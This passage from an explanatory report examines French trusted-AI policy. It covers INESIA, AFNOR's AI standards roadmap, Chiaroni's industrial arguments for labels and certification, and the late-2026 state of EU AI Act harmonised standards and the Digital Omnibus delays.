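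The state funded generative AI, but the Cour des comptes lists no such Grand Défi among the measures the state paid for from 2023 to 2025. Those measures include shared digital resources and an extension of the Jean Zay supercomputer.

### Did INESIA inherit the Grand Défi?

The state created a body to evaluate AI, the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA). It began on 31 January 2025, according to LNE (2025), shortly before the international AI summit in Paris. Its four members are the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, Inria, the LNE and PEReN, a government centre of expertise on regulating digital platforms.

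INESIA's task is to bring together the main bodies that already work on AI evaluation and security, as Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) explains. It is not a separate legal entity, and the DGE leads it jointly with the SGDSN, the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security. Its remit, which covers national security and public trust in AI, is much broader than the reliability of industrial products. The government's strategy document, Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), presents INESIA as a European first, but this is true only within the EU, since the United Kingdom set up its institute in 2023.

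Some of INESIA's members took part in the Grand Défi. Inria was a founding partner of Confiance.ai, and both Inria and the LNE worked on PRISSMA. But SystemX, which ran Confiance.ai, is not a member of INESIA, nor are the CEA and AFNOR. The LNE had been evaluating AI for more than 15 years by 2025, so its expertise predates the Grand Défi.

The one personal connection is Guillaume Avrin, who spoke for the LNE at the January 2022 webinar with Chiaroni and was France's national AI coordinator by March 2024. That post is attached to the DGE, which jointly leads INESIA. This may have helped ideas spread, but it isn't evidence that INESIA adopted the Confiance.ai method, and no known document records a transfer of staff, tools or procedures. The evidence better supports the conclusion that INESIA shares some members with the Grand Défi but is not its successor.

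INESIA also started slowly. The state planned to give it €36 million from France 2030, but by 30 June 2025 it had not committed any of that money or chosen an operator to manage it. In September 2026 Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme, also under France 2030, on evaluating the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026) does not mention INESIA, so the programme may be separate from the institute. INESIA published its first work on 7 December 2026, nearly two years after its launch, according to Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026).

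## Why did he tie standards and labels to European industry, and how has that fared?

Chiaroni saw trusted AI as a major industrial opportunity and thought standards were the way to help companies take it. With Arno Pons of Digital New Deal, he presented trust as a way for European industry to win back markets from large American technology companies. French companies have since gained more of a voice in standards work. But by October 2026 only one European standard had legal force under the AI Act, and there is no good evidence that certified AI sells better.

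### How a voluntary standard gains legal weight

Companies don't have to follow any standard, but following a harmonised one brings a legal benefit. For AI, the process began in May 2023, when the European Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk systems. National bodies such as AFNOR send experts to their joint AI committee, JTC 21, which writes the drafts. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks each finished standard against the AI Act and, if satisfied, submits its reference for publication in the EU's Official Journal.

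Once the standard is published, a manufacturer whose high-risk system follows it has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities start by assuming the system meets the law. The European Commission noted in its request that the presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers. A company that follows a standard on record-keeping, for example, still has to show separately that its system is robust.

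A manufacturer can also prove compliance in its own way, but it must then convince an assessor that its method is good enough. Most companies will probably prefer the standard, so the experts who settle its details decide much of what the law requires in practice. Hub France IA's *Plateforme de normalisation de l’IA*, an account of workshops the French AI association held with AFNOR, urged companies to take part for this reason.

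This route matters less for Chiaroni's leading examples. Cars and aircraft come under their own EU safety laws, and the AI Act mostly does not apply to them directly. Legislators are due to add equivalent requirements to those laws. The route matters more for medical devices, because the AI Act applies to them alongside the medical device rules.

### AFNOR's mandate and its six axes

In May 2021 the state asked AFNOR to create the standards needed to certify critical AI-based systems. It committed €1.2 million, according to ActuIA, less than 3% of Confiance.ai's budget. Standards work is fairly cheap for a state because companies and laboratories usually pay for their own experts' time. The mandate was also openly about national influence. Hub France IA lists promoting standards "of interest to France" among AFNOR's tasks, along with developing a national strategy and building a community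 of companies and researchers to carry it out.

About 260 French organisations and specialists took part in a consultation in summer 2021, and AFNOR then wrote a roadmap. AFNOR probably published it in early 2022, since ActuIA reported it as recent on 25 April that year. Hub France IA's date of March 2021 can't be right, because AFNOR's *IA* (2025), a slide presentation, puts both the mandate and the consultation after that month and says the consultation was used to build the programme.

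The roadmap has six axes:

1. **Trust.** Standards on security, safety, explainability, robustness, transparency and fairness. Each property would get a definition, technical requirements, and metrics and controls for checking it.
2. **Governance and management.** Standards on how a company manages quality and risk when it develops AI.
3. **Oversight and reporting.** Ways for people to take over when a system leaves its normal operating range, and for companies to report serious incidents before they spread.
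4. **Certification bodies.** Requirements for the skills, methods and tools of the organisations that assess AI.
5. **Digital tools.** Standards for qualifying simulations and connecting them with one another, including those that use synthetic data.
6. **Access.** Simpler ways for companies to find and use standards, starting with a consultation platform.

The axis on digital tools takes up Chiaroni's earlier concern about whether simulators can be trusted. Standards for certification bodies matter because a certificate is worth little if the body that issued it doesn't understand machine learning.

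### Bringing in the start-ups

AFNOR had trouble interesting smaller companies in standards. ActuIA reported that many French firms, especially start-ups and medium-sized companies, worried about regulation but did not see why standards mattered to them. Patrick Bezombes, who chaired the French standards committee on AI, insisted that the work was not just for large groups.

In December 2021 the SGPI and AFNOR announced a partnership with France Digitale, an association of more than 1,800 start-ups and investors. France Digitale would join the French AI standards committee and, through it, take part in European and international standards work, where there had been very few start-ups. ActuIA quotes Chiaroni as calling it "fundamental" to make start-ups more mature on regulation and standards. Maya Noël, France Digitale's managing director, expected the new rules to make some AI projects more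 expensive and warned against underestimating the burden on the smallest companies.

The agreement gave France Digitale a lasting role in standardisation. *Our work on standardisation*, published by the association, lists a permanent seat on AFNOR's AI commission and a place in a CEN-CENELEC group that represents start-ups and small firms. A seat lets the association object to a draft, but it is hard to tell how often it has changed one.

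AFNOR and Hub France IA also started an awareness project in October 2022, planned to last 16 months. Its nine workshops drew 251 attendances, probably counting some people more than once. The organisers concluded that companies using AI knew too little about the coming regulation and nothing about the standards. They did not think the lack of knowledge about standards was very serious, since most users will never design a system.

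### The €50 billion market

In his best-known economic claim, Chiaroni described "a major industrial issue", with a market estimated at €50 billion. He said that supporting the companies involved required standardisation and a solution based on trust. AFNOR was still using this statement in its 2025 presentation.

The statement gives no source, year or region for the estimate, and it doesn't specify whether the figure covers all industrial AI or only trusted AI, which could differ greatly in size. The total also depends on what counts as AI. If a factory buys a €1 million robot with a €20,000 vision system, one analyst might count the whole robot and another only the software. The figure shows that Chiaroni thought the stakes were large, but not how much certification would add to sales.

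In the same statement, he also said that society will accept AI only if people trust the applications and find them useful. On this view, certification is partly a condition for having a market at all. That is a more modest argument, and easier to defend, than the claim that European firms would get a larger share of the market.

### Official labels and a European NIST

The claim about market share comes from the Digital New Deal report on trusted AI as a strategic opportunity for digital and industrial sovereignty, which makes 18 proposals. Chiaroni and Pons outlined the main proposals in joint answers to ActuIA in July 2022.

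They contrasted an ethical, transparent European "AI of the Enlightenment" with American AI that serves a few Silicon Valley companies and Chinese AI that monitors and rates citizens. They argued that trusted AI would let European industry win or regain markets that Big Tech dominates. The contrast is too simple, since American and Chinese manufacturers also need AI that works safely in a car or a hospital.

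Chiaroni and Pons wanted official labels rather than private ones that companies award themselves, because they thought self-labelling would make dominant companies even more opaque. They proposed a separation of powers so that a company selling a product would not judge it alone. Charters would set out values, regulation and harmonised standards would turn these into requirements, and other bodies would handle labels, audits and investigations.

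They also wanted a European counterpart to NIST, the US standards and measurement institute, or to France's LNE. It would issue labels for the whole EU and aim for influence beyond it. The LNE is the closer model because it already issues certificates, while NIST mostly develops measurements and guidance.

Other proposals were more about industrial strength than safety. Chiaroni and Pons called for common governance of AI and data, and for an industrial AI alliance like Gaia-X, the European data-sharing project. They also proposed an "InfraTech" grouping of start-ups that make software infrastructure, which together would offer a complete package that made it cheaper for smaller companies to enter the market. This would address a weakness in the labelling plan, since a label doesn't help a company that can't afford to build a competitive product.

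For official assessment, the EU relies on a network of national authorities and independent assessors called notified bodies, rather than a central laboratory that issues labels. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act that July, confirms that a product containing high-risk AI does not automatically need a notified body. If the law for that product allows it, the manufacturer can check conformity itself using harmonised standards. This is stricter than a private label, because the requirements are public and authorities can check compliance, but it leaves more to the manufacturer than Chiaroni and Pons wanted.

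ActuIA reported in October 2022 that Confiance.ai and the German association VDE would create a Franco-German label for trusted and responsible AI. The work on labels seems to have continued in the AI Trust Alliance, but it is not clear whether any product ever received the Franco-German label.

### Does trust win markets?

In December 2021, ActuIA reported on a survey by the consultancy EY-Parthenon in which manufacturers confirmed a need for certification or validation. Confiance.ai heard similar views from its own partners. This is some evidence of demand, but it doesn't show that buyers would pay more for certified AI or prefer a European supplier.

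Franck Gambelli of UIMM, the French metal industry federation, was sceptical. In *Normalisation en matière d'intelligence artificielle*, he advised standards bodies not to artificially stimulate the market for certification and training. He argued that what matters in a factory is whether a machine is safe and predictable, whatever technology it uses. On this view, every buyer already expects trustworthiness, so suppliers can't charge much extra for it. Gambelli also complained that the people who use machines at work were largely missing from standards committees.

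Gambelli's argument partly supports Chiaroni, who also wanted to assess the whole product. Gambelli shared Chiaroni's fear that digital giants could reduce manufacturers to suppliers of a cheap commodity. But he disagreed about the remedy. He wanted AI standards to fit into existing machine-safety practice, with experts who knew industry in charge.

Cost is a more immediate problem for small suppliers. At the workshops, AI suppliers feared a "colossal" effect on their business and said that small firms could hardly afford to buy standards and put them into practice. Buying the documents is the smaller expense. The German standards body DIN sells *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard, from €173.40, so ten documents at that price would cost about €1,700. A few days of an engineer's time can cost as much, and a company may need months to change its processes and assemble the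 evidence.

The Digital Omnibus offers some relief by extending a simpler way of meeting the quality-management duty from the very smallest firms to all small and medium-sized companies. It also calls for standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of existing product laws, so that manufacturers don't have to test and document the same thing twice. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, finds these changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has mainly bought itself time. The criticism seems fair for small companies that build high-risk systems, since they still have to meet most of the same requirements.

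Large firms can also afford to send people to committee meetings for years, which gives them an advantage. If a committee decides that a system must keep a particular kind of log, a manufacturer whose product already does so changes nothing, while its competitors have to redesign theirs. The advantage is probably temporary, but it goes to whoever took part in the committee, whether that is a French start-up, a French industrial group or the European office of an American company.

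The pressure to finish quickly may have made this worse. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to let small groups of already active experts finish delayed drafts, and to allow publication without a formal vote if the earlier public enquiry was positive. The two organisations replied in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that the measure was temporary and that the enquiry remained open to everyone. But when they skip the final vote, they deal with comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard, so the first version could leave a small firm's valid objection unaddressed. The range of experts on JTC 21 has also come up in a complaint to the European Ombudsman.

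Certification does not keep American companies out either. The consultancy FeelAgile's *Guide ISO 42001* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services among the early holders of certificates for ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Like the LNE's process certificates, these don't show that a given product is safe, but they suggest that large American suppliers will get certificates when customers ask for them. A European standard is open to any supplier that meets it, so it can't reserve a market for Europeans by itself.

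No known study compares sales of certified and uncertified AI products. Such a comparison would be difficult because the European system is still incomplete and companies that seek certificates early may already be stronger than their rivals. The French government nonetheless remains convinced that influence over standards helps industry. In the preface to the *Stratégie française de normalisation 2025-2030* (2026), industry minister Sébastien Martin says that whoever writes the standards shapes the markets. The strategy ranks France fourth in the world for the number of standards committee secretariats it holds, but warns that many active experts are close to retirement. It plausibly explains how influence could help French companies, but does not measure what they have gained from it in AI.

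### Where the standards stand in late 2026

The first standard written to support the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and its reference appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It is the only harmonised standard so far, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated 21 October 2026).

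EN 18286 covers how a company organises, controls and documents its AI work, as Article 17 of the Act requires. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates in claiming that the standard "changes everything", because a manufacturer that follows it gets no presumption that its training data are suitable or that its system copes with bad weather. Those technical questions were central to Chiaroni's proposal, and the standards for them are still in preparation. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed drafts on risk management, data quality, bias, cybersecurity and conformity assessment, among other subjects. The German public enquiry on the risk management draft closed only on 11 November.

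The original deadline for the standards was April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed it, and then missed a later one. Legislators gave these delays as one reason for the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

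The delay gives the committees time to finish but postpones any commercial benefit for companies that prepared early. The Omnibus will also leave fewer suppliers with a legal reason to seek an assessment. It limits the term "safety component" to AI whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and excludes AI that only assists users or improves performance.

French proposals are difficult to trace into the European texts because committees work by consensus and their drafts have many contributors. Hub France IA says France led European work on the characteristics of trusted AI and on a catalogue of risks. The likely counterparts in the Luxembourg list are a trustworthiness framework and a checklist for AI risks, both still drafts in July 2026. The framework's three parts cover logging, transparency and human oversight, which match only some of AFNOR's priorities.

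Some of the other axes have advanced through international work. ISO 42001, which the roadmap mentioned as a possible future harmonised standard, came out in 2023, but CEN and CENELEC wrote EN 18286 as a separate standard for the AI Act. A 2025 international standard sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, which covers part of the fourth axis. The Luxembourg list of major standards includes none on qualifying simulators. In September 2025 CEN and CENELEC postponed new proposals not directly linked to the Commission's request. Simulation was not one of the request's ten subjects, so a French proposal on it would probably have had to wait.
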